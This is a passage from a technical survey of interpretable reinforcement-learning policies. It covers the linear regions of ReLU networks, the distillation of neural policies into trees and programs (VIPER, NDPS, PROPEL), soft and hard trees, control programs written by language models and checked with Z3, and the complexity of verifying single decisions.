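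Verma and colleagues' car program does jump, so no ReLU network can copy it exactly. The closest a network can get is a steep ramp in place of the jump. If the state consists of whole numbers, however, the ramp can sit in a gap between them. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, uses the formula

ReLU(f − c + 1) − ReLU(f − c)

which is 1 for every whole number f ≥ c and 0 for every smaller one. With c = 3, an input of 2.5 would give 0.5, but no state has that value. One further unit can join several such conditions with "and". Gross had language models write all the weights of small policy networks in this way, with no training. In all 18 runs across three small environments, the first network written achieved the best possible probability of success.

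A network can also reproduce jumps if its final step picks the largest of several outputs, since that choice can change abruptly. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) encodes an oblique tree as a network with one output per leaf, and the largest output always belongs to the leaf the tree would choose. Gradient descent can then train the network, and the trained network converts exactly back into a tree.

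### How many regions a network has

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit cuts the state space along a flat border. With m units and n state variables, the number of regions is at most

1 + m + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from m. Randomly chosen weights reach this maximum. The pole's network has m = 2 and n = 1, which gives 3. With 16 units and four variables the formula gives 2,517 regions, a small fraction of the 65,536 conceivable patterns.

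Adding layers can greatly increase the maximum number of linear pieces, because one layer can map several regions of the state space onto the same values, and the next layer can then divide all those regions at once. For x between 0 and 1, the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it twice gives two peaks and four linear pieces. Ten such layers produce 1,024 pieces from 20 units, whereas a single layer of 20 units produces at most 21. Montúfar and colleagues generalised this in 2014. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) restates their result: a network with n₀ inputs and L layers of width n can have at least p^(n₀(L − 1)) regions, where p is n/n₀ rounded down. The maximum therefore grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) summarises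 later work that tightened these bounds and extended them to other architectures.

The 2014 bound describes the best possible choice of weights. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026), a tutorial, concludes from it that deep networks are exponentially more expressive than shallow ones with the same number of parameters, but training doesn't seem to find weights that come close to the bound. Hanin and Rolnick showed that a randomly initialised network with N units and n inputs has on average at most roughly Nⁿ/n! regions, however the units are arranged in layers. For three layers of 32 units and two inputs, that is 96²/2 = 4,608. They then trained such networks to memorise random labels, a task where extra regions should help, and the count never rose by more than a small constant factor. Their explanation is that a unit creates many regions only if its sum crosses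 zero repeatedly as the input moves along a line. The folding network has exactly the weights needed for this, and gradient descent is unlikely to coordinate the layers so precisely.

Exact region counts fit this well. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) trained networks with four inputs to separate three clusters of points and listed every region. The right-hand column below gives the value of the one-layer formula for the same total number of units.

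| Layers of 16 units | Regions counted, on average | One-layer formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 41,449 |
| 3 | about 223,000 | 213,053 |
| 4 | about 624,000 | 679,121 |

The match is worse for very narrow networks. Four layers of four units averaged 448 regions, compared with 2,517 for one layer of 16 units.

Even "surprisingly few" regions are far too many to read. A network with four inputs, four layers of 16 units and a single output has 913 weights and constants, but writing out 624,000 linear rules in four variables would take about three million numbers, even before describing the regions. The individual regions are simple. Gaines and Bi prove that the average number of sides is at most twice the number of inputs, whatever the size of the network. With four inputs the average is at most eight sides, so most of the tests on a typical path through the equivalent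 64-level tree are redundant.

Programs that list the regions exploit this. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) describes a method that starts from the activation pattern of any one state. It uses linear programs to find which units' borders form sides of that pattern's region, flips each of those units in turn to get the neighbouring patterns, and repeats. From the pole's middle region, flipping the first unit leads to the left-hand region and flipping the second leads to the right-hand one. The search never tries the impossible pattern, since the second unit's border doesn't touch the left-hand region.

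Vincent and Schwager report that networks with only a few hundred units can have between 100,000 and a million regions in the set of inputs under study. Gaines and Bi gave up counting the regions of a network with eight inputs and 128 units after reaching eight million. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, counting regions exactly is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer. Verifying properties of ReLU networks is hard for related reasons. Stargalla and colleagues also found six definitions of "region" in use, and one small network in their paper has from three to seven regions depending on the definition.

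### How many rules a policy uses in practice

A controller visits only part of its state space, so the total number of regions may matter less than the number it passes through. Cohan and colleagues tested whether training packs regions densely around the states that the policy visits most, which would allow finer control there. They used 18 policy architectures, with 32 to 192 units, on four simulated locomotion tasks. They took the path of the fully trained policy, joined successive states with straight lines, and counted the region borders that these lines crossed at each stage of training. On HalfCheetah, their main example, the count rose by only about 50% during training, and the other tasks gave similar results. The density of regions depended mainly on the number of units and slightly on depth. Paths made by random actions had densities in the same range.

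The policy's own path also grew longer as it learned to move, so it crossed more borders per episode even though the regions were hardly finer. Networks that Cohan and colleagues trained to imitate a finished policy crossed significantly fewer borders, and the density of their regions did not rise during training. Cohan and colleagues suggest that a network trained by reinforcement learning keeps divisions from its early exploration, but they did not establish the cause.

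Wabartha and Pineau counted the linear rules that a neural policy applied while controlling the "cheetah", a simulated running robot. The policy used about 950 different rules in 1,000 steps, even though running is repetitive. They call this policy small, but it had two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. With 2,048 units, even a short movement is likely to switch at least one on or off.

Neighbouring rules may therefore differ very little, and Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that the rules share many of their underlying weights. The figure of 950 measures the length of a complete list of the policy's rules, and may greatly overstate how many distinct things the robot does. The number of rules also depends heavily on network size. Orfanos and Lelis's 32-unit policy for HalfCheetah, a similar robot in a different simulator, used only about 2,000 patterns over 100 whole episodes. In Wabartha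 and Pineau's own tests, policies with a single layer of four units used four to ten rules per episode, though they received only about half the reward.

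## How the regions and the linear rules are found

Orfanos and Lelis trained a small ReLU network and translated it into a program. The designer has little control over the result, because training determines the number of rules and where the tests are placed. Most other methods fix the form of the program first and then search for the best policy of that form, which is hard for two reasons.

One problem is that a hard test gives gradient descent no useful derivative. Suppose the upper threshold in the pole policy is an unknown number t, so that the action is −x if x ≤ t and −1 otherwise. At a lean of 1.4, the action is −1 for every t below 1.4 and −1.4 for every t from 1.4 upwards. The derivative of the action with respect to t is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. Moving t does change the average reward over many starting leans, but the derivatives at the individual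 states don't show whether it rises or falls.

The other difficulty is the number of possible structures. In their car-racing experiments, Verma and colleagues allowed up to five nested if statements and 29 sensors. There are 42 ways to nest five tests. If each test reads one sensor, that makes 42 × 29⁵, or about 860 million, arrangements, not counting the choices of thresholds and controllers.

Many researchers avoid both problems by imitating a neural policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers work up to 2024, lists 22 works that fit a tree or program to an existing policy and 13 that learn the tree or program directly.

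### Imitating a neural teacher

In distillation, researchers train a neural policy, the teacher, and record the action it takes in each state it visits. They then fit a simpler policy, the student, to these pairs of states and actions, so the student itself needs no reinforcement learning. But the student makes small mistakes, which take the system to states that the teacher never visited. The recorded data don't cover those states, so the student's mistakes get worse.

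DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, deals with this by collecting data where the student goes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and tried it on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. Each round has four steps:

1. Run a mixture of the teacher and the current student, and record the states visited.
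2. Look up the teacher's action in each of those states.
3. Add these pairs to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Fit a new student to the whole collection.

In the notation of *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), the mixture is βπ* + (1 − β)π̂, where π* is the teacher and π̂ is the student. Often β is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards, so the student then acts alone. If the student steers a car towards a wall, the next round's data include how the teacher would have steered away.

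DAgger treats all mistakes alike, and a small tree has to make some. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, give each state a weight that reflects how much is at stake there:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward the teacher can expect from state s, and the minimum is over all actions a. The weight is the value lost by taking the worst action once and then following the teacher. If the teacher's action is worth 10, the weight is 0.1 when the worst action is worth 9.9, and 10 when the worst action is worth 0.

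Their algorithm, VIPER, follows DAgger up to the fitting step. It then draws a new training set from the pooled data, picking each state with probability proportional to its weight, so the second state in this example turns up 100 times as often as the first. CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm, fits a tree to this resampled set. On average, resampling has the same effect as changing CART's measure of error, so CART doesn't need to be modified. After the last round, VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds. If the teacher has no Q-function, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the teacher takes each action.

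Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show the difference between counting a student's mistakes and measuring the value it loses. The teacher walks k steps to the left and then one step down, for a reward of T. The student is simpler and can only go left at every step or right at every step. Going left matches the teacher everywhere except at the last step, but earns nothing. Going right earns T − α, where α is less than 1, although it disagrees with the teacher much of the way. Counting mistakes therefore favours the student that goes left, even though the one that goes right loses less value.

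The guarantees differ in the same way. Let T now be the number of steps in an episode and ε the student's average training error. With DAgger, the student's total reward falls short of the teacher's by at most roughly uTε, where u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose in any state. If one mistake forfeits all later reward, as when a pole falls over, u grows with T and the bound grows with T². With the weighted error, the bound is roughly Tε. Heavy weights make ε larger, so u still affects this bound unless the student gets the critical states right. Neither guarantee extends to trees, whose training error isn't convex, so VIPER itself is a heuristic. With more than two actions, its weights can also overstate the reward lost to a mistake, because the student may not pick the worst action.

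The weighting helped on the video game Pong. Bastani and colleagues described the game by seven numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, and found the smallest tree that reached a given score.

| Score (maximum 21) | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

Smaller trees are also quicker to verify, which was the goal. But VIPER's advantage over simpler imitation may depend on tree size, since *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that a simpler distillation method does about as well for small, interpretable trees. Continuous actions can also make the trees very large. On the HalfCheetah robot task, VIPER needed 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, while its teacher scored 4,189. On the much easier cart-and-pole task, a tree with continuous actions and linear rules in its leaves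 needed only three nodes for a perfect score.

DAgger and VIPER both need access to the teacher throughout training. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, instead fit a simple policy, such as a linear one, to a fixed record of the teacher's behaviour. Their objective favours actions with a high advantage, which is Q(s, a) − V(s), and penalises squared differences between the student's and the teacher's action probabilities. They have financial trading in mind, where the choice of whether to buy matters little most of the time but a great deal at a few moments. However, the record still covers only the states that the teacher reached.

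### Searching for programs near the teacher

CART cannot produce a program with PID controllers in its branches. Verma and colleagues' method, neurally directed program search (NDPS), collects data as DAgger does but replaces the fitting step with a search over programs.

The teacher first drives a lap, and the search finds a starting program that imitates it. In each round the current program drives a lap, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken at every moment. The search then lists programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first. It tunes the constants in each by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of earlier trials to choose the next one. The program whose actions are closest to the teacher's over all the recorded laps becomes the current program. The search ends when a round doesn't increase the reward.

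Verma and colleagues also ran the search with parts removed. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds, and a dash means that twelve hours of search found no program that could finish.

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS without if statements | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Search without a teacher | 2:07.09 | – |
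| NDPS without data from the program's own laps | – | – |
| NDPS without the sketch | – | – |

The teacher, the program's own laps and the sketch were all needed on the harder track, Aalborg. The if statements mattered much less. Removing them made the program 0.04 seconds slower on one track and about six seconds slower on the other. Most of the driving skill was therefore in a single set of PID controllers, and these results are weak evidence that having several regions helps.

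A search can work without a teacher if the space of programs is small enough. *Scheduling That Speaks* cuts a program at a random point, regrows it with random rules from the grammar, tunes the weights of each variant by Bayesian optimisation and keeps the best. This worked with as few as 100 training episodes. However, its programs use only five summary features, and each branch picks one of five ready-made scheduling rules, so the search space is far smaller than with 29 sensors and continuous actions.

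The NDPS programs were 13% slower than their teacher on CG-Speedway-1 and 45% slower on Aalborg. One likely reason is that the teacher did things the programs could not express. When no program can copy the teacher exactly, the closest copy may not be the best program, as in the corridor.

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, try to keep the teacher within reach. Their method, PROPEL, starts from a simple program π and alternates between two steps. In the update step, it adds a neural correction f to the program and trains f by reinforcement learning while π stays fixed. The combined policy is

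h(s) = π(s) + λf(s)

where a small λ keeps h close to π. In the projection step, PROPEL fits a new program to h by imitation, and this program becomes the next π. NDPS and VIPER amount to a single projection, from a teacher that someone trained without regard to what the student can express.

After T rounds, the average gap between PROPEL's programs and the best program in the language is of order σ√(1/T + ε) + β. Here σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, β their bias, and ε the error of each projection. The bias and projection errors don't accumulate from round to round, but more rounds don't remove them. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which nobody has shown for car racing.

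The next table gives the median lap time in seconds over 25 training runs, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets. A dash means more than half of the runs crashed. PROPEL produced programs with PID controllers in one version and trees in the other.

| Driver | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 79 (24%) | 90 (28%) | 101 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
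| NDPS | 108 (24%) | 127 (28%) | 163 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| VIPER | 84 (24%) | 88 (28%) | 111 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| PROPEL, program | 94 (4%) | 119 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 125 (16%) | 257 (16%) |
| PROPEL, tree | 78 (4%) | 79 (4%) | 110 (16%) | 119 (24%) | 236 (36%) |

NDPS and VIPER crashed exactly as often as the neural driver, presumably because they were trained to imitate it. PROPEL did much better, but it started from a hand-written PID controller that was very slow (313 seconds on G-Track) and never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from the neural policies instead, it too failed on several tracks, so its better results were partly due to the hand-written controller.

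### Driving on unseen tracks

The racing experiments are also a main source of the claim that programs generalise better than neural networks. In the NDPS tests, the programs completed all four tracks unseen in training, and the neural drivers crashed on all four. The PROPEL tests covered all 20 combinations of a training track and a different test track. Programs typically finished in 10 of these and neural drivers in 2. In 8 of the 20, however, the neural driver had mostly crashed even on its training track. In the other 12, programs typically finished in 5 and neural drivers in 2.

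Verma and colleagues suggested that a well-designed sketch rules out policies that suit only the training track. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs finished because they drove slowly. The reward at each moment is

βv cos θ − |v sin θ| − v|d|

where v is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. The earlier experiments used β = 1. Rajabpour and colleagues retrained the neural drivers with β = 0.5, which halves the reward for forward speed and leaves the penalties for moving sideways or off centre as they were.

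They trained 30 networks on G-Track-1 (also called CG-Speedway-1), differing only in their random starting point, and 13 learned to finish a lap. Of those 13, 76% also completed G-Track-2 and 69% completed E-Road, the two unseen tracks on which the earlier neural drivers had crashed. On Aalborg, only 4 of 15 networks learned to finish, but all four completed both unseen tracks. The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds, or the average distance before a crash.

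| Track | NDPS | Neural, β = 1 | Neural, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed at 1,608 m | 1:48 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed at 1,902 m | 1:54 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed at 1,688 m | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed at 3,232 m | 2:46 |

The cautious networks that learned on G-Track-1 were slower than the program on all three tracks. Only four learned on Aalborg, but they finished all three tracks faster than the program. This is good evidence that the representation did not cause the earlier crashes. It doesn't show that neural training is as dependable, because more than half the networks never completed their own training track. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL would lose their advantage if they found faster programs.

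They also point to sparse inputs. A network that reads every sensor can pick up accidental correlations, whereas the accelerator program reads only two. The retrained racing networks still had all 29 sensors, so the evidence comes from another benchmark, a grid world called Karel. A network given only the neighbouring cells and its own last action trained on grids of at most 12 × 12 cells, then scored full marks on 100 × 100 grids in four of five tasks. A network given the whole grid scored 0.01 or less on the large grids in all five.

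One of Verma and colleagues' results fits the speed explanation less well, because the neural driver crashed before it had much time to speed up. When the program's two sensors each failed half the time, the neural driver travelled 21 metres on CG-Speedway-1 before crashing, while the program travelled 1,976 metres.

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to be easier to read and verify, and to need less training when the language supplies useful building blocks. They also expect programs to generalise better on tasks that need a data structure such as a stack or a queue. Piecewise linear policies have no such data structures, so this advantage would apply to programs written in richer languages.

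### Training a tree on reward alone

A tree can be trained without a teacher if its tests are soft. A soft test sends each state down both branches at once, with shares s and 1 − s, where

s = σ(α(w · x − t))

The sigmoid function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α sets how sharply. The weight of a leaf is the product of the shares along its path, and the action is the weighted sum of all the leaves' outputs (Hellouin de Menibus, 2025, *SPLIT-PO*, bachelor's thesis). The action now has a gradient with respect to every threshold. But the policy is curved rather than piecewise linear, and no single path explains an action. Designers therefore usually harden the tree after training by turning each soft test back into a hard one.

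Hardening can ruin a good policy. Take a soft tree for the pole with one test, x > 0, sharpness α = 2, and leaves that give −1 if the test holds and 1 if it fails. The action works out as

u = −σ(2x) + (1 − σ(2x)) = −tanh(x)

which is close to −x near upright. From a lean of 0.4 with no disturbance, the next three leans are 0.22, 0.11 and 0.06. The hardened tree is the two-rule policy that chattered earlier and never settled. The gentle response near upright came entirely from blending the two leaves.

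*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) hardens the tree during training instead. In its interpretable continuous control trees, a hard tree chooses every action and a soft copy supplies the gradients. A tree that chatters therefore gets a low reward while training can still correct it. The gradients are only approximate, because the soft copy is a slightly different function from the hard tree.

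The same trick reduces each test to one variable. A test starts with a weight for every variable, and a softmax function turns the sizes of the weights into shares that add up to 1. For example, weights of 2 and 0.5 give shares of 0.82 and 0.18. The hard tree uses only the first variable, but the gradient still reaches both weights, so the choice of variable can change during training. Each leaf holds a linear rule, and a similar selection can limit that rule to a few variables.

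Paleja and colleagues report that, across six tasks, these trees matched or beat the alternatives, with gains of up to 33% in driving, and had 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the neural policies. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports competitive results on additional driving tasks but notes that harder problems may need larger trees.

The designer of a control tree must choose its shape in advance. Hellouin de Menibus starts with a full tree and gives each test a gate that training can close. When a gate is closed, every state that reaches that test takes the right-hand branch. The resulting trees had as few as one to three leaves. They matched a neural network on an inverted pendulum, but on a simulated lunar lander they scored from 130 to 285, compared with the network's 287.

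*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton et al., 2024) describes SYMPOL, which also keeps the tree hard throughout training. SYMPOL trains axis-aligned trees with unmodified standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Because the tree is not converted after training, there is no conversion loss.

*Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles* (Qiu and Zhu, 2022) also softens the structure of the program. Its method, π-PRL, builds one large tree that contains every program up to a given depth. Wherever the grammar offers a choice, such as between ending with a controller and adding another if statement, the tree computes both options and mixes them with adjustable weights. Training alternates between updating the constants in the programs and updating these weights. At the end, π-PRL keeps the option with the largest weight at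 each choice and trains the remaining program further.

This search takes surprisingly few training steps. On a task in which a four-legged robot walks to a random goal, the search and the final training together took 3.5 million steps, while training the chosen structure from scratch took 4 million. In a maze, the search and final training took 8 million steps, and training from scratch took 4 million.

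Qiu and Zhu tried linear rules in the branches, and blends of ready-made neural skills such as "run forward" or "jump". The table gives the robot's final distance from the goal (for Pusher, the object's) as a share of the starting distance. The last column is for programs that imitated a neural policy.

| Task | Linear rules | Neural skills | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Cross Maze | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
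| Ant Random Goal | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Pusher | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

Training on reward clearly beat imitation when the programs could use neural skills. With linear rules alone, the four-legged robot barely approached its goal, even though π-PRL's linear programs ran well in the straightforward locomotion tasks that Orfanos and Lelis used. The programs with neural skills are readable only at the top level, since each skill is a network. Qiu and Zhu also keep the if-tests soft in the finished program. This avoids any loss from hardening them, but even the version with linear rules is therefore not piecewise linear when it runs.

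### Programs written by language models

A language model can propose a program's structure and constants together. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated hot steel rolling mill, which reduces a heated slab to a target thickness over several passes. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll.

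In each iteration, the model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) describes three strategies in words, picks one and writes it as a Python function. The simulator runs the function on eight scenarios and returns a detailed breakdown of the reward, which the model uses to revise the program or try something different. Siboni and colleagues ran 52 searches with 730 iterations in total.

The best program scored 55.5, against 41.0 for a simple controller with three hand-written rules. Only one search found it, and the median search reached 30.4, below the hand-written controller, so the best score depended heavily on repeated attempts. In 81 further test cases, the best program broke the mill's force and torque limits 13 times, and the hand-written controller broke them 4 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so newer models would probably succeed more often.

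Readable code allowed an automatic audit. Z3, an SMT solver, proved that all 174 programs under study never remove too much thickness, never exceed the reduction limit and never output a negative reduction. The whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program. An early version of the audit tool mistranslated the code and reported a proof for 63 programs, including the best one, that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. For the best program, this property is false. Siboni and colleagues fixed the fault and concluded that such tools need tests of their own.

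The best program also got stuck on 5 of 42 scenarios outside the range used in the search. In one, the slab was 5.400015 mm thick, the target was 2 mm and the limit for the next pass was 3.4 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm was over the limit, so the program skipped its finishing rule and set a reduction of about 0.5 mm. The mill does not apply reductions below 1 mm, so the thickness did not change at that pass or any later one. The program never broke a safety rule, and the audit had no rule that required progress. Running four different programs on each job in the simulator and keeping the best result reduced the failures to one.

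In the published excerpt, this program is piecewise linear apart from rounding, if the current reduction limit counts as an input. Its tests compare quantities such as grain size and force with thresholds. The reduction is thickness × (1 − e^(−strain)), which is linear in thickness because the strain is fixed in each branch, and it comes to 55%, 33% or 10% of the thickness. The waiting time rises linearly with excess temperature between two limits, and the rolling speed is constant in each branch. The policy networks whose weights Gross had language models write are also piecewise linear, because they consist of ReLUs.

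A language model can also write programs that are not piecewise linear. Rajabpour and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter coding model to write programs for finding a path through a sparse maze. After 21 iterations, it produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that keeps a queue of places to explore. The program solved mazes of 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 cells perfectly, while a neural network with memory averaged about 0.1 out of 1 on both sizes. This was a single run, and the algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells. Because the program loops and its queue can grow with the maze, no fixed list of regions and linear rules describes it for mazes of every size.

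## Checking what a policy does in a single decision

Z3 proved that a program never exceeds the reduction limit using only the program and the range of its inputs. It needed no model of the rolling mill because the property concerns one decision at a time. Most questions of this kind are about either whether any state in a given set can lead to a given action, or how far a state can move before the action changes. The second question matters for any controller with noisy sensors, because a small measurement error should not turn "brake" into "accelerate".

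Neither answer can show that the closed loop stays safe, because both cover only one step.

### One linear program per region

Suppose linear inequalities describe the set of states in question. The largest action that the policy can take there comes from three steps:

1. For each region, combine the region's inequalities with those of the set.
2. Maximise the region's linear rule subject to all of them. If no state satisfies them all, the region lies outside the set and drops out.
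3. Take the largest of the results.

Minimising instead gives the smallest action. Each linear program also returns the state where its extreme value occurs, so if the property fails, the engineer gets a counterexample.

In the pole example, consider leans from 0.5 to 1.5. The left-hand region contains none of them. The middle region covers those from 0.5 to 1, where u = −x falls from −0.5 to −1. The right-hand region covers the rest, where u is always −1. The action therefore lies between −1 and −0.5, and the policy reaches both ends of that range.

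Checking both bounds for a policy with N regions takes at most 2N linear programs, each solvable in polynomial time in the number of variables and inequalities. Questions that compare two states, such as whether a thicker slab ever gets a smaller reduction, require one linear program for each pair of regions. That is about N² programs, so the total time is still polynomial.

If both the region and the set are boxes, no solver is needed. The action is largest where variables with positive weights are at their upper ends and those with negative weights are at their lower ends. Tian and colleagues' four-box example includes the rule u = −0.204 − 1.801x₁ − 1.868x₂, with x₁ between −1 and 0 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The action is largest at (−1, 0), where it is 1.60, and smallest at (0, 1), where it is −2.07.

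When a policy jumps at the border between two regions, a linear program may return the wrong action there, because it includes all of a region's borders, even border states that belong to the neighboring region. This can raise a false alarm but can't hide a real violation.

### How far a state can move

Bastani and colleagues call a policy ε-robust at a state if it takes the same action in every state whose variables each differ from the original ones by at most ε. For a tree with a constant action in each leaf, they find the largest such ε by looking for the nearest leaf with a different action. One linear program per leaf minimises ε subject to the tests on the path to that leaf and to

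|sᵢ − s₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every variable i

where s₀ is the original state and s is a state in the leaf. The smallest result is the distance to the nearest change of action. For example, suppose a leaf with a different action covers x₁ > 0.3 and x₂ ≤ 0.1, and the current state is (0, 0.5). To get there, x₁ must rise by 0.3 and x₂ must fall by 0.4. Both can move at once, so the distance is 0.4.

If the action is continuous, almost any change in the state changes the action slightly, so the question needs a tolerance. At a lean of 0.9, the pole policy's action is −0.9. Increasing the lean can change the action by at most 0.1, because the motor is nearly at its limit. Reducing the lean to 0.7 changes the action by 0.2, so with a tolerance of 0.2, the distance is 0.2.

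The method needs no model of the dynamics, so Bastani and colleagues could use it on Atari Pong. They checked their 769-node tree at five random states, and each check took just under 2.9 seconds. The distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. These distances are hard to interpret because a single ε treats a unit of the ball's position like a unit of the paddle's acceleration. The 7,967-node tree from DAgger has about ten times as many nodes, and each check took about thirteen times as long, at 36 to 40 seconds.

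For comparison, Bastani and colleagues checked a neural Pong policy at the same five states with the verifier from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). Four of the checks took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour. Reluplex gives a yes-or-no answer for one value of ε, so each check used four runs to narrow ε to within 0.1. The tree's distances were accurate to within 0.00001.

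However, the two policies were not equivalent. The tree's teacher read images from the screen, so Bastani and colleagues trained a separate network on the seven state variables for this test. The distance to the nearest state where the action changes may have differed between the network and the tree.

### Why network verifiers branch

A network doesn't come with a list of its regions, so a verifier has to bound the output in some other way. The simplest way is interval arithmetic, which computes the range of each unit's output from the ranges of its inputs. We can apply it to the pole policy in its network form, u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1), again for leans from 0.5 to 1.5.

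| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + 1) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| u | 1 − 2.5 + 0 = −1.5 | 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0 |

The true range is −1 to −0.5. The computed range is three times as wide because interval arithmetic treats the two units as unrelated. An action of 0 would require x to be 0.5 in the first unit and 1.5 in the second at the same time.

Splitting the interval at x = 1 makes the upper bound exact. From 0.5 to 1, the second unit is off, and the action lies between −1 and −0.5. From 1 to 1.5, interval arithmetic gives −1.5 to −0.5, so the action is at most −0.5 across the whole interval. The lower bound in the right half is still too low. But the second unit is on throughout that half, so the verifier can replace the unit's output with x − 1, and the formula reduces to u = −1 there.

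Verifiers repeat this in a procedure called branch and bound. They compute a quick bound and stop if it proves the property. Otherwise they choose a unit that could be either on or off, split the problem into those two cases, and bound each one. The pole's first unit never needs a split, because x + 1 is positive throughout the interval. But if m units remain undecided, there can be up to 2ᵐ cases. Katz and colleagues report that this growth limits general solvers to very small networks. Reluplex splits on a unit only when it has to. It starts from trial values that may violate the rule output = max(0, input) at some units, then repairs these violations one at a time.

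Tighter bounds also reduce the number of splits. Instead of a fixed range, a verifier can keep one straight line above each undecided ReLU and one below it. For z between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(z) lies below 0.5z + 0.25 and above αz, for any α from 0 to 1. Substituting z = x − 1 into the pole policy gives

−x + α(x − 1) ≤ u ≤ −0.5x − 0.25

The right-hand side is at most −0.5. With α = 1, the left-hand side is −1. Both bounds are exact without any split, because the lines preserve how each unit depends on x. With α = 0, the lower bound would be only −1.5, so the choice of slope matters. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes such slopes by gradient ascent (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the true function add up, so verifiers still have to branch.

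### The worst case

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A polynomial-time method that worked for all such networks would therefore also give polynomial-time methods for many other search problems for which no such method is known.

A standard member of that family is 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. A network can add up one such unit per clause, so its first output is 0 exactly when every clause holds. To rule out fractional inputs, a second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. For inputs between 0 and 1, each of these terms is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. The clauses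 can therefore all be satisfied exactly when some input in this range makes both outputs 0.

This network is small, with one hidden layer, but it has at least 2ᵛ regions for v variables, because each unit ReLU(2x − 1) cuts every existing region in two. An equivalent tree would need at least as many leaves. The region-by-region method would still take polynomial time in the size of the tree, but the tree would grow exponentially with v. Rewriting a network as a program can therefore replace a hard solver problem with a very long program, without reducing the total computation. The method is fast only for policies with few regions.

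*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) counts one class of models as more interpretable than another if questions about its individual decisions are computationally easier to answer. The models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. One class is perceptrons, which compare a single weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold.

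| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs to flip to change the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs alone settle the output? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

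Problems that are coNP-complete are about as hard as NP-complete ones, and researchers believe that the classes Σ₂ᵖ and #P are harder still.

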